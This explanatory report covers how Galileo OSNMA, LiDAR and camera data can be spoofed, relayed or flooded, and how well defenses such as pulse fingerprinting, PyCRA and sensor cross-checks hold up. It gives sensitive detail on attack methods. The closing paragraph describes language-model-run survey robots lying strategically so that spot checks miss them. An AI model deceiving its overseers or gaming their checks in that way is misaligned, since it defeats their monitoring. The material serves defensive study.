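This requirement is easy to meet for a device that keeps running. A clock that drifts by one part in a million takes nearly six months to be 15 seconds wrong, and Ardizzon, Laurenti and colleagues discuss which quartz oscillators are suitable in *It's Galileo time*. The requirement is harder to meet for a receiver that starts up without the correct time. It can't safely get the time from the satellites because, according to the guidelines, a time computed from authenticated data is not itself authenticated. A secured internet connection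 would work, but many ships and trackers lack one. NAVISP's *Final Presentation EL1-075* (2026) describes a European project to design a low-cost secure time service for this purpose, using telecommunications satellites.

Attackers can also target the clock directly. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) describes three attacks that depend on a manipulated time reference. One gets a receiver to accept recorded signals, and the other two use forged signals with valid tags. In the most elaborate attack, the forged signals are consistent across two frequencies, so comparing the frequencies doesn't expose them.

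### Who uses it

The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) lists mostly professional users. New trucks and buses in the EU have needed tachographs with OSNMA since December 2025. Furuno has presented a timing receiver for critical infrastructure, and Romania requires authenticated positioning on new patrol vessels. Qualinx has built OSNMA into a chip for wearables and asset trackers. Standards bodies are adding it to their specifications for civil aviation receivers. These developments don't help ships in the Gulf that have 15-year-old receivers.

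The Centre acknowledges that OSNMA does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) adds that a Finnish study found strong jamming could degrade the authentication itself. If a receiver then falls back on unauthenticated signals, an attacker can jam first and spoof afterwards, but if it doesn't, a jammer alone can stop it from reporting a position.

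### A genuine message that arrives late

OSNMA authenticates the contents of the messages but not the signals' arrival times, and a position depends on both. The EU guidelines state that the resulting position "cannot be considered authenticated" because the distance measurements are unverified.

Suppose someone sets up an antenna at point *A* and retransmits everything it picks up to a receiver somewhere else. The signal from satellite *i* first travels the distance *d*ᵢ from the satellite to *A*. It then takes another microsecond to pass through the relay and reach the receiver, and this delay is the same for every satellite. If the receiver's clock is fast by *b*, its pseudoranges are

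*ρ*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ + *c*(*b* + 1 microsecond)

A receiver at *A* with a clock one microsecond faster would measure exactly these values, so the equations give *A* as the position and *b* + 1 microsecond as the clock error. The receiver's true location doesn't appear in the calculation. If its clock was really 40 microseconds fast, the receiver calculates an error of 41.

The relayed tags still verify because the relay has not changed any bits. They arrive one microsecond late, well within OSNMA's 30-second limit. This limit also barely restricts the relay's distance. A one-microsecond delay requires the relay antenna to be within 300 meters of the receiver, but an antenna 3,000 kilometers away could add as little as 10 milliseconds, which is still well within the limit.

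Replaying a recording is easier to stop. The tags and keys in an hour-old recording still match each other, but the time in the message is an hour behind, so a receiver with an accurate clock will reject it. This is why Fernandez Hernandez (2025) lists time from an external source among OSNMA's requirements.

### Relaying to a place of the attacker's choice

A simple relay can only make a receiver report the position of the relay antenna. In *Cryptography Is Not Enough*, Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues (2022) removed this restriction by delaying each satellite's signal by a different amount. Like ordinary spoofing, this changes the signals' relative timing, but it leaves the message contents unchanged.

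The team received the signals near the target and retransmitted them in less than 24 milliseconds. A commercial receiver and a software receiver both computed false positions, some almost 4,000 kilometers from the true one. The team also simulated a 2.43-kilometer trip around a reservoir 6 kilometers away. It argues that an attacker could fake any position on Earth with two receiving stations in suitable parts of the world and a network link.

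Commercial receivers could not yet check the signatures, so the team ran the experiment with ordinary signals and inferred that the checks would have passed. That inference looks sound for OSNMA, because the contents were unchanged and 24 milliseconds is tiny compared with 30 seconds. The team also assumed that the attacker could overpower the genuine signals and that the receiver had no other defenses against spoofing.

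A receiver that is already following the real satellites is harder to deceive. In a careful takeover, the attacker has to line up the counterfeit with the genuine signal. The bits in OSNMA's tags are unpredictable, so the attacker has to guess each one almost as soon as it begins to arrive. Seco-Granados, Gómez-Casco and López-Salcedo (2020), in *Detection of Replay Attacks to GNSS based on Partial Correlations*, showed that this guessing slightly distorts the signal, and that a receiver with a fairly clear view of the sky can detect the distortion. A receiver that has just been switched on lacks this protection because it isn't yet following the real satellites.

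### Hiding a secret in the ranging code

Another approach protects the timing code as well as the message. A receiver measures distance using this code, which is a public, repeating pattern of short pulses called chips. Chimera (Chips Message Robust Authentication), which the US Air Force Research Laboratory is testing, replaces some chips with secret markers. The receiver records the signal, gets the key shortly afterwards, and checks whether the markers were in the right places.

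The working draft *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Fast Channel Chimera Marker Key Package* (Cole and Shah, 2026) describes two ways to deliver the key. The slow channel uses the navigation message and takes minutes, while the fast channel uses the internet and takes seconds.

Motallebighomi and colleagues argue that their attack also defeats Chimera, but this claim is less convincing. Their equipment rebuilt each signal from the public code, so the copies would have lacked the markers. Copying markers off the air is difficult because satellite signals are weaker than the background noise, and a receiver finds them only by averaging over many chips. The attack would probably work against a version of Chimera that authenticates only messages, which the Air Force also planned to test.

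GPS users can't use Chimera yet. NTS-3, the experimental satellite that carries it, was due to launch in 2022, but rocket delays pushed the launch to August 2025. In *Launch delays hamper near-term impact of GPS experimentation program*, Albon (2025) quoted a Space Force official who warned that time was running out to put the satellite's technology on the next generation of GPS satellites. In August 2026, Cole and Shah still described Chimera as an experiment, with an adapted version proposed for a future GPS service.

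Europe is further along with its Signal Authentication Service, which encrypts the whole ranging code of one Galileo signal. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, users download encrypted excerpts of the code in advance and decrypt them with OSNMA keys that the satellites release later. The receiver can then compare an excerpt with the signal it recorded. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) reported a two-hour trial on September 16, 2026, during deliberate interference tests in Norway. Receivers computed their position from five satellites, one more than the minimum. The service still has to go through validation in 2027.

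Xona Space Systems, a private company, has its own version, which inverts 21 of every 1,023 chips in the signal (Anderson and Gunning, *Performance Characterization of Pulsar's Software-defined Watermark Verifier*, 2026). A receiver that ignores the change loses only about 4% of the match with its own copy of the code. Checking the inverted chips gives a receiver 32 bits of security each second, so a forger has roughly a one in four billion chance of success. Xona announced in *World's First Authenticated Satellite Pseudorange from Orbit* (2025) that it had authenticated a distance measurement from a satellite this way.

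These schemes make it much harder to produce an arbitrary position, but they do not stop a simple relay, which copies the markers or encrypted code with the rest of the signal. A user of both Galileo services would know only that the signals came from Galileo and that some antenna, not necessarily the user's own, had received them at the displayed position. ESA's head of Galileo engineering therefore goes too far in saying that with both services "users will know they can trust the position their device is showing".

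### What a receiver can check for itself

To detect a relay, a receiver needs evidence from outside the cryptography, such as its own clock. When a relay takes over a working receiver, the clock error jumps, by a microsecond in the example above, which doesn't happen with a healthy clock. But after an hour without satellites, a clock that drifts by up to one part in a million could be wrong by 3.6 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay from 1,000 kilometers away. Reducing that distance to 300 meters would take a clock about 3,600 times as steady, which typically means a far more expensive oscillator or an atomic clock. Internet time doesn't solve the problem because it is usually accurate only to tens of milliseconds, according to the EU guidelines.

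Signal power is easy to check because receivers already measure it. A counterfeit signal normally has to be stronger than the genuine one, and the extra power shows up in the receiver's automatic gain control, the circuit that reduces amplification when the input is strong. An attacker who closely matches the genuine signal's power may avoid detection. Ordinary interference also raises the power, so this check might produce constant false alarms near a war zone.

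The direction signals arrive from is stronger evidence of a replay, because genuine signals come from all over the sky, whereas a relay usually transmits them from one place. With two antennas a distance *D* apart, a signal at an angle θ to the line between them travels *D* cos θ farther to one antenna than to the other. For antennas 10 centimeters apart, the difference is 10 centimeters for a satellite low in the sky along that line and zero for one directly overhead. If the difference is the same for every satellite, the signals share one source. The check needs a second antenna, matched electronics and some space, so it is easy to install on a ship but hard to fit into a wristwatch. Reflections from buildings can cause errors, and an attacker with several transmitters might defeat the check.

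A receiver can also search for the genuine signals, which may still be present beneath the stronger false ones. *Looking into the Galileo Signal Authentication Service* describes a prototype that does this, along with other checks against replay. Here too, reflections can look like a second signal. The guidelines also suggest comparing the satellite-derived position with readings from wheel or motion sensors. This can detect a truck that appears to leave the road, but not a slow false drift like the one in the 2013 yacht test.

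### When the owner arranges the relay

All these checks are weaker when the attacker owns the receiver. Suppose a leasing contract requires a machine to stay in Hamburg, and a receiver bolted to it sends signed positions to the leasing company. The operator moves the machine to Rotterdam, about 400 kilometers away, but leaves an antenna in Hamburg and relays the signals it picks up to the receiver, which is inside a metal enclosure.

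The enclosure blocks the real satellite signals, so the relay does not have to overpower them and none remain beneath the relayed signals to be detected. The operator can adjust the signal power in private until it looks normal. If the receiver was off during the move, it recorded neither the journey nor any jump in its readings. The relay adds at least 1.4 milliseconds of delay, which a clock drift of one part in a million could hide after 23 minutes. Even if a real network link brought the delay to 20 milliseconds, the same drift could hide it in less than six hours. Galileo's tags would still verify, as would the receiver's signature and attestation.

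Authenticating the ranging code would still make this fraud harder. With OSNMA alone, the operator could fake the Hamburg position using signals received in Rotterdam, as Motallebighomi and colleagues did over longer distances. If the ranging code were also authenticated, the operator would probably need the antenna in Hamburg and a link fast enough to carry the raw radio signal.

The guidelines recommend protecting the receiver and antenna against tampering. A seal would prevent the operator from replacing the antenna with a cable, but not from putting the whole sealed unit in a metal enclosure. The leasing company could add a precise clock with its own battery and set it before handing over the machine. If that clock stayed accurate to 10 microseconds, the relay antenna could be at most 3 kilometers away. The company could also time the machine's replies to a nearby computer it trusts,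 a method that a later section examines for AI chips.

The easiest way for the operator to get around the precise clock would be to let the battery run down and report a fault. The contract would have to cover this case, for example by requiring someone from the leasing company to visit the machine and reset the clock.

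## False and missing objects in LiDAR and camera data

A LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. False signals should therefore be easier to recognize than in a satellite receiver, which depends on signals from elsewhere, because a LiDAR can compare what it receives with what it sent. But early models sent identical pulses on a fixed schedule, so they accepted almost any flash of the right wavelength as an echo. Almost all robotaxi services rely on LiDAR to find other road users, usually together with cameras, which have their own weaknesses.

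### How a LiDAR measures distance

If an echo returns after a delay *t*, the object's distance is

*d* = *ct*/2

where *c* is the speed of light. The division by two is there because the light travels out and back. An object 10 meters away returns an echo after about 67 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts it by 15 centimeters. The LiDAR repeats the measurement in thousands of directions, and each result becomes a point in a three-dimensional map called a point cloud.

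*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) explains that a LiDAR sensor records how the returning light varies over time, picks out a peak and normally discards the rest of the recording. A false pulse brighter than the true echo can therefore replace it.

If a pedestrian stands 20 meters ahead, the true echoes take 133 nanoseconds to return. A brighter false pulse that arrives after 67 nanoseconds moves a point from the pedestrian to an empty spot 10 meters away. The same pulse adds a point in a direction where nothing reflects the laser. If the false pulse arrives almost immediately, the point can vanish, because most LiDARs discard readings below a minimum distance, where their measurements are unreliable.

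### Points, detections and driving

A false point cloud does not always change what a vehicle does. An object detector, usually a neural network, searches the cloud for shapes such as cars and people, and it may recognize a car that has lost most of its points. Tracking software then follows each object from scan to scan, and planning software decides whether to brake. An attack that fools the detector only in occasional scans may therefore not cause a crash.

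### From ten false points to a missing pedestrian

The first attack, by Petit and colleagues in 2015, was a relay. According to Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, the team sent the LiDAR's own pulses back to it from another location, which put false points into the cloud. If the relay is at distance *L* and adds a delay *τ*, the false point appears at

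*d* = *L* + *cτ*/2

A relay can't return a signal before receiving it, so the false object never appears closer than the attacker's equipment. The car would have to brake for the attacker even without the false object.

Shin and colleagues removed this limit in 2017. Their target sensor fired on a regular schedule, so they could predict its next pulse and send a false echo early. They controlled only about 10 points. They also blinded the sensor with a strong continuous beam, which hid a metal plate about 40 centimeters across for less than four seconds. These were laboratory tests, but The Register's *Researchers blind autonomous cars by tricking LIDAR* (2017) quoted the team's argument that the threat is serious because a car at 60 miles per hour needs 55 meters just to brake. If a false obstacle appears within that distance, the car has no time to check whether it is real.

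In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Xiao and colleagues repeated Shin's attack on a Velodyne VLP-16, a popular spinning LiDAR, to try to fool the object detector. They could inject only about 60 false points, far fewer than a real car produces at close range, so they searched for arrangements of points that the neural network would classify as a car. Sun and colleagues later used about 200 points, also on a VLP-16. Cao and colleagues argued that the same attacks would also work on a higher-resolution Velodyne model of similar design.

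Hiding a real object is more dangerous than inventing one, since the car drives into it. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) sent false echoes that placed points below the LiDAR's minimum distance, so the sensor discarded them. They could remove about 4,000 points, enough to hide a pedestrian, but only within 10 meters and with a target moving at 5 kilometers per hour or less. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes a similar hand-aimed system, PLA-LiDAR, that could inject thousands of points into a spinning LiDAR.

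### Nine LiDARs compared

Nearly all of this work used one LiDAR model from 2016. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) examined nine models, six of them newer designs. Using better optics, the researchers injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16, in shapes they chose. A realistic car directly ahead takes only about 2,000 points, so they could fake one without exploiting any weakness in the detector.

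The VLP-16 was also the only model on which the researchers could choose the shape of the false object. They could not do this even on the closely related VLP-32c, because it fires two lasers at once. The attacker's beam is wide enough to hit both receivers, so every false flash produced two points at the same distance. This casts doubt on the earlier assumption that results from the VLP-16 would carry over to similar models.

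The newer models had one of two features that manufacturers had added to stop neighboring LiDARs from interfering with one another:

- *Pulse-timing randomization* varies the interval between pulses, so an attacker can't predict the next one. A variation of 0.3 microseconds can shift a false point by 45 meters.
- *Pulse fingerprinting* gives each measurement a pattern that its echo must match. The Hesai XT32 appears to send pulses in pairs and to check the gap between them.

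Both features defeated attacks that depend on precise timing, including the one in *You Can't See Me*. But an attacker who only wants to hide something doesn't need to control where the false points land. Sato and colleagues flooded the LiDAR with pulses at a higher rate than its own, so that a false pulse fell within almost every measurement. This scattered the points of real objects to random distances. In an outdoor test, the detector in Apollo, Baidu's driving software, missed five real cars for more than 10 seconds.

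The team then modeled the effect in a driving simulator. A car running Apollo approached a parked sedan at 40 kilometers per hour, ten times under each condition.

| LiDAR | Protection | Share of points removed within the affected angle | Simulated crashes when the attack began 18 meters away |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 78% | 10 of 10 |
| VLP-32c | None | 72% | 10 of 10 |
| Robosense Helios | Timing randomization | 25% | 10 of 10 |
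| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprinting | 2% | 0 of 10 |

The 25% for the Helios is misleadingly low because this model also scans far above and below the road. In the central band, where other vehicles appear, the flood removed about the same share as on the other models. Timing randomization therefore did little against flooding in the simulated drive. Fingerprinting did much better because a random pulse rarely matched the expected gap. The attack on the XT32 still fooled object detectors in up to 32% of cases but never caused a crash, probably because the tracking software kept track of objects when the detectors missed them.

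Neither randomization nor fingerprinting consistently protected against invented objects. The team added fake cars to recorded scenes and reproduced the randomization of five LiDARs. One detector design reported the fake car every time when trained on the public nuScenes dataset, but the version used in Apollo reported it only 10% of the time on average. A detector that learns to recognize a car from 10 points rarely misses a real one, but it also reports very crude fakes. Fingerprinting at the XT32's level lowered the success of invented objects by only 3% on average, because the roughly one hundred points that still got through were enough.

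A more complex fingerprint would help, but eye-safety rules limit the laser's total power. If the sensor splits each measurement into *N* pulses, each pulse gets 1/*N* of the power and the range falls to roughly 1/√*N* of its single-pulse value, so four pulses would halve it.

### Tests at 60 kilometers per hour

None of these experiments showed that an attacker could hit a small sensor on the roof of a fast car. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a system that tracks the target automatically. Earlier systems searched for the LiDAR in ordinary camera images, which worked only up to about 5 meters in the team's tests. An infrared camera, which detects the LiDAR's own laser, found the sensor from more than 100 meters away.

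On a private road, a person drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, while the attack equipment operated from up to 110 meters away. The first target was a Livox Horizon, which uses timing randomization. At 60 kilometers per hour, flooding hid the pedestrian in at least 96% of measurements until the car was 20 meters away, which is about its braking distance at that speed. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 20 and 40 meters. Higher speed did not make the attack less reliable.

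The team also got around fingerprinting by concentrating the flood on the part of each scan that contained the target, which made chance matches far more common. In the laboratory, this removed 100% of the points in the chosen area on a Hesai AT128 and 96% on the XT32, while ordinary flooding removed at most about 20%. The XT32 had prevented every simulated crash in the earlier study, but given this attack, that result no longer shows that fingerprinting is enough.

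The road test of this stronger attack, on the AT128, is less convincing. At 60 kilometers per hour, the reported success rate was 100% beyond 40 meters but 50% between 20 and 30 meters. At that closer range, the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time even without an attack. If success means that the detector missed the pedestrian, the attack made no visible difference there. Beyond 50 meters, however, the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and never found the pedestrian with it.

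The final tests used a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped 7 meters short of an inflatable car when there was no interference, but drove into it under attack. An attack also made the vehicle stop for a nonexistent wall and stay there for as long as the attack lasted. These tests covered the whole chain from laser to brakes, but the vehicle was traveling at only 5 kilometers per hour in the collision test and 15 in the false wall test. It carried a VLP-32c, which has neither protective feature.

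### New defenses and a mirror

Fingerprints become harder to match by chance if they vary in more than one way. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, designed a chip that sends pairs of pulses with a random gap Δ*t* and a random ratio of strengths *r*. It accepts an echo with measured values Δ*t*′ and *r*′ only if

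|Δ*t*′ − Δ*t*| ≤ *τ* and |*r*′ − *r*| ≤ *ε*

where *τ* and *ε* are small tolerances. Distance and dark clothing weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio survives the trip. With a pedestrian 40 meters away and the LiDAR under a flooding attack, the method preserved 73% of the measurements, compared with none without it. The chip did not check pulses live in this experiment. The team scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the strength check to the recordings afterwards, so 73% is only a rough guide to how a finished sensor would perform.

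Yoshida and colleagues tried to recover the true scene from recordings that a LiDAR normally discards. Many LiDARs measure several directions at once. An attacker's flood of pulses produces the same pattern in all of those measurements, while true echoes differ because they come from different objects. The team trained a neural network on simulated attacks to find and remove the shared pattern. In tests of a real attack on a nearly production-ready LiDAR, the network recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles when the LiDAR was stationary and 73% when it was driven at up to about 30 kilometers per hour.

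Neither defense would help against a mirror attack, which needs no laser. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to add objects to a point cloud and to remove them. In *MirrorDrift*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used a mirror to make a vehicle miscalculate its position. Many robots estimate how they have moved by aligning each point cloud with the previous one. A mirror creates a reflected copy of the surroundings, and turning the mirror back and forth makes that copy move. The software then mistakes some of this movement for the vehicle's own.

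The team drove an electric wheelchair carrying an AT128 past a full-length mirror that someone turned by hand. Three positioning programs made errors of 3.5 to 6 meters, and an error of less than a meter is enough to take a vehicle out of its lane. The AT128's fingerprinting could not prevent this because the mirror reflected the sensor's own pulses, just as a relayed Galileo signal still carries valid tags. The attack's main limitation is distance. In simulations, placing the mirror carefully gave little advantage when it was more than 3 meters from the route. The positioning programs also ran without satellite navigation or wheel sensors, either of which could have exposed the error.

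*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) demonstrates that lasers can also mislead this kind of positioning, but notes that the attack may work poorly on LiDARs with randomized or fingerprinted pulses.

### Four ways to falsify a camera image

A camera records whatever light reaches it and, unlike LiDAR, has no echo to authenticate, so the simplest attack is to show it a picture. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues projected an image of a pedestrian onto a road, and a Tesla on Autopilot braked for it. A stop sign flashed briefly in a digital billboard advertisement also made the car stop. These tests used a commercial car in motion, so they are the strongest evidence of the four, although the car's software has since changed.

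An attacker can also use light to exploit the way a camera reads its sensor. Most cameras have a rolling shutter, which captures an image one row at a time. If a sensor reads 1,000 rows in 20 milliseconds and exposes each only briefly, a 2-millisecond flash brightens only about 100 rows, so a flickering light produces stripes across the image. In *They See Me Rollin'*, Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) used a laser to produce such stripes on seven cameras and calculated that the stripes could make detectors miss up to 75% of objects. They tested this on a bench and with recorded images, not on a moving vehicle.

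Some cameras have an image stabilizer, which senses shaking with a gyroscope and compensates for it. If sound disturbs the gyroscope, as in the drone experiments, the stabilizer blurs a picture that would have been sharp. In *Poltergeist* (2021), Ji, Cheng and colleagues used this to make detectors miss objects, mistake one object for another, or report objects that were not there. They tested the attack on a smartphone camera in a moving car, but its pictures did not control the car.

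The fourth route is electromagnetic interference, which changes the voltages that represent each pixel's brightness as they travel to the converter. In *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2022) altered images this way without shining light at the camera, and disrupted a barcode scanner in a bench test. They targeted CCD sensors, which are found mainly in scientific and professional cameras. Cars generally use another type, so the result is only weak evidence that the attack would work on cars.

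### How much risk there is on the road

Sato and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to using their equipment to attack the LiDAR of self-driving vehicles on public roads, although the equipment is expensive. Xiao and colleagues note that some researchers doubt whether attacks on sensors are practical outside the laboratory.

The team's tracking results show that an attacker can aim accurately enough, despite earlier doubts, at least on a straight, flat road. The system turned only from side to side, and the team knew the height of the LiDAR in advance. A hill or a passing truck would probably interrupt the attack, but an attacker can choose a quiet, level stretch of road. The effect on a self-driving vehicle at speed is harder to judge, because a person was driving in the fast tests and the team measured only detections. In the tests where software was driving, the vehicle moved slowly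 and used an old LiDAR. Nobody has publicly shown such an attack causing a self-driving vehicle to crash at speed.

Vehicles with several kinds of sensor should be harder to fool, but the Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian had a radar as well as cameras. A second LiDAR may add little protection, because manufacturers tend to avoid scanning the same area twice. A camera could still detect a pedestrian missing from the LiDAR data, but the vehicle's software then has to resolve the conflict. If it brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker can stop the car by fooling only one. If it brakes only when both do, the attacker can prevent braking by hiding the obstacle from one.

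An attacker can also make false LiDAR data agree with the camera image. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *cyber attacks can fool lidar on autonomous vehicles* describes research in which carefully placed LiDAR points defeated a system that combined LiDAR with a camera. A single camera measures distance poorly, so false points in the same direction as a real car can match the image even if they put the car at the wrong distance.

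The largest uncertainty is whether these attacks work on the vehicles that companies operate. Waymo's robotaxis use LiDARs that are not for sale, so Sato and colleagues could not test them. They also did not test LiDARs that use a longer wavelength or a continuous beam. Before publishing, they informed companies that develop self-driving cars, and they acknowledged that these companies may have their own countermeasures. Flooding should also be easy to notice, because it fills part of the scene with random points that are otherwise rare. A car that slowed down whenever this happened would avoid most of the danger, but anyone with the equipment could then hold up traffic.

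Flooding is a credible threat to vehicles that rely mainly on one of the tested LiDARs and have no such alarm. The published results do not show whether it is also a credible threat to robotaxis.

### What a signed log would show an investigator

Suppose a self-driving car whose LiDAR signs every point cloud hits a pedestrian after someone has flooded the LiDAR. From the valid signatures, the investigator can tell that nobody deleted the pedestrian from the log after the crash, and that the sensor never gave the driving software a clear shape to detect. Without signatures, the investigator might suspect the car's maker of editing the log to shift blame from its software to a sensor. But the log can't establish that the road was empty, and the signatures would be valid whether the sensor was attacked, broken or dazzled by another car's LiDAR.

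The points may show signs of the attack, depending on the method. Flooding leaves random points where the pedestrian should be. False echoes below the minimum distance leave a gap, but a dark surface could also cause one because it reflects little light. A fake wall can look exactly like a real one, so the investigator would need camera footage to show that the road was clear.

The best evidence of flooding, the full recording of the returning light, is usually gone by then. Yoshida and colleagues used that recording to separate true echoes from false ones, but vehicles normally store only the finished point cloud. Rahul Bulusu's *SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) lists this kind of poor visibility after a failure among four main gaps in the field. Part of the reason vehicles don't keep the full recording is its size. A LiDAR with 32 rows of 1,800 directions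 produces 57,600 points per scan. At 800 samples per direction, the full recording of one scan contains about 46 million values. At ten scans a second and one byte per value, 30 seconds would take up about 14 gigabytes. Keeping the full recording of every journey would take too much storage, but a car could hold the latest 30 seconds in memory and save them, signed, after a collision.

An investigator with that recording might find the pedestrian's true echoes among the attacker's pulses. If the attacker had used a mirror, the recording would contain only genuine echoes of the LiDAR's own pulses, and the investigator would have a better chance of finding the mirror in the camera footage.

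## Checks made before a reading is signed

If a car kept its LiDAR's full recordings, an investigator could look for traces of an attack after a crash. A device could also test for these traces before it signs a reading, or sign enough data for a verifier to test later. Engineers have proposed many such tests, but the evidence that they work is weaker than the evidence that the attacks do. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen found that most defenses against signal injection had only theoretical support, and that the few working versions were limited in scope.

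### Switching the emitter off without warning

LiDARs, radars and the magnetic encoders that measure wheel speed are active sensors, which act on their surroundings and measure the response. In 2015, Yasser Shoukry and colleagues proposed a test for them called PyCRA (Physical Challenge-Response Authentication). The sensor switches its emitter off at times an attacker can't predict, for periods short enough that it loses little data. The receiver should pick up nothing during these periods, so any signal it does detect probably comes from an attacker.

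An attacker can respond by stopping as soon as the emitter stops. PyCRA assumes that nobody can do this fast enough, because detecting the silence and switching off a transmitter both take time. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes an extended version with a "confusion phase" that makes the start of a silence harder to recognize.

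Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) showed in *Sampling Race* that the assumption can fail. They built PyCRA's test into a medical drop counter, which uses infrared light to count the drops in an infusion pump, and bypassed it completely with cheap parts. The original PyCRA design took 200,000 samples a second, or one every 5 microseconds. A summary of *Sampling Race* gives the attacker's reaction time as 2.8 microseconds. If the emitter goes dark just after one sample, the attacker's light goes out 2.8 microseconds later. That is still 2.2 microseconds before the next sample, which therefore records the expected darkness.

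A sensor would need about 360,000 samples a second to catch this attacker reliably, and more if the attacker had faster parts. The confusion phase does not help if the attacker can still react between two samples. Shin and colleagues concluded that no robust, general defense existed for active sensors. Randomized or fingerprinted LiDAR pulses are harder to spoof because the attacker has to match a pattern instead of just stopping transmission, but they also have weaknesses.

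Another option is to keep the challenge from reaching the attacker. *Physical Sensing Verification for Cognitive ISAC against UAV Spoofing via Digital Twins* (2026) examines a radio system that distinguishes real drones from replayed echoes. The system sends a fresh probe signal shaped so that very little of it travels towards the suspected relay. In 768 replay attempts, the system never acted on a false drone, and it failed to act on only one of 768 real ones. But these rates depended on the conditions. With a thinner wall in the scene, the probe test accepted 13% of the replays. When real drones reflected four times as much power as expected, one version of the test rejected all of them.

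These methods make spoofing harder for an outsider, as long as the sensor can check for a false signal before the attacker reacts to its challenge, or can hide the challenge. They do much less against an operator, who can put a real object in front of the sensor. If the operator drips water through the drop counter, the sensor receives only its own infrared light, so PyCRA detects no attack.

### Switching the sensor off instead

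A thermometer emits no signal that could be turned off to check for spoofing. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe another check, which Rasmussen developed with Youqian Zhang. It switches the sensor on and off in a secret pattern. While the sensor is off, the converter should record almost zero, so any other voltage must have entered through the wiring.

The converter takes two samples for each of *n* secret bits, and the bit determines whether the sensor is on for the first or the second. To change the reading undetected, an attacker must interfere only while the sensor is on, which requires guessing every bit. The chance of success is 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a million for 20 bits.

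The warehouse thermometer would need a small change to use this method. The interference in that example lowers the voltage by 80 millivolts, but the amplifier can't output less than zero, so the off samples would look normal. If the device connected a known 300-millivolt source in place of the transducer, the same interference would lower the reading to 220 millivolts and expose the attack. Xiao and colleagues mention an alternative, a dummy circuit that picks up the same interference as the sensor but doesn't respond to the quantity being measured.

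This check is one of the better defenses against an outsider with a radio transmitter. An operator can pass it simply by putting the thermometer in a chilled box. An operator who can connect a probe to the wiring might also be able to follow the switching and react in time, as the attacker did in *Sampling Race*.

### Comparing two sensors

Suppose a vehicle has two position sensors, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1 meter. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41 meters. An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off when the readings differ by more than 4.24 meters. If the errors are normally distributed, this happens 0.27% of the time without any spoofing.

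An attacker now shifts one of the sensors by *δ* meters. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Lie Rarely, Lie Big*, give the chance that a single comparison raises the alarm as

*P* = Φ((*δ* − *τ*)/(*σ*√2)) + Φ((−*δ* − *τ*)/(*σ*√2))

where *τ* is the alarm threshold, *σ* is each sensor's standard deviation, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *z*. For the two position sensors, this gives:

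| Size of the lie | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.3% |
| 2 m | 6% |
| 3 m | 19% |
| 4.24 m | 50% |
| 6 m | 89% |
| 8.5 m | 99.9% |

The check catches a spoofed offset of 4.24 meters only half the time, because the sensors' random errors are as likely to shrink the gap between the two readings as to widen it. Lowering the threshold to two standard deviations would catch it 84% of the time. But at one comparison a minute, untampered sensors would then cause about 65 false alarms a day instead of four, and a verifier would probably stop investigating them.

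A constant false offset is easier to detect over many readings. The average of 100 differences has a standard deviation of only 0.14 meters if the errors are independent, so an offset of half a meter stands out. Real errors are often not independent, though, since a badly calibrated sensor is wrong by the same amount every time. Two perfect readings will also differ by a meter if the vehicle is traveling at 20 meters a second and its sensors' clocks are 50 milliseconds apart.

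Anand and Pappas also use a test that adds up small discrepancies. It keeps a running total *S*, and after each difference *r* it replaces *S* with the larger of zero and *S* + |*r*| − *κ*, where *κ* is an allowance for ordinary error. The alarm goes off when *S* passes a limit. An attacker who knows the honest reading before choosing the false one can still defeat this test by staying within *κ* of it. With the paper's allowance of 1.69 standard deviations, the attacker could shift the average of our two position sensors by about 0.85 meters indefinitely. Requiring each sensor to send its signed reading before receiving the other's would remove this advantage from an outsider who controls one sensor, but an operator can usually read both anyway.

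The paper's setting is a team of survey robots, run by language models, that can re-measure one another's results, though doing so uses resources. When re-measurement is rare, a dishonest robot does the most damage by telling a few very large lies about the places the others are least likely to check. When re-measurement is common, many small lies hidden in the noise do more damage. Random spot checks therefore have to cover the inconvenient places and the last readings before a deadline, which the other robots have less time to check.

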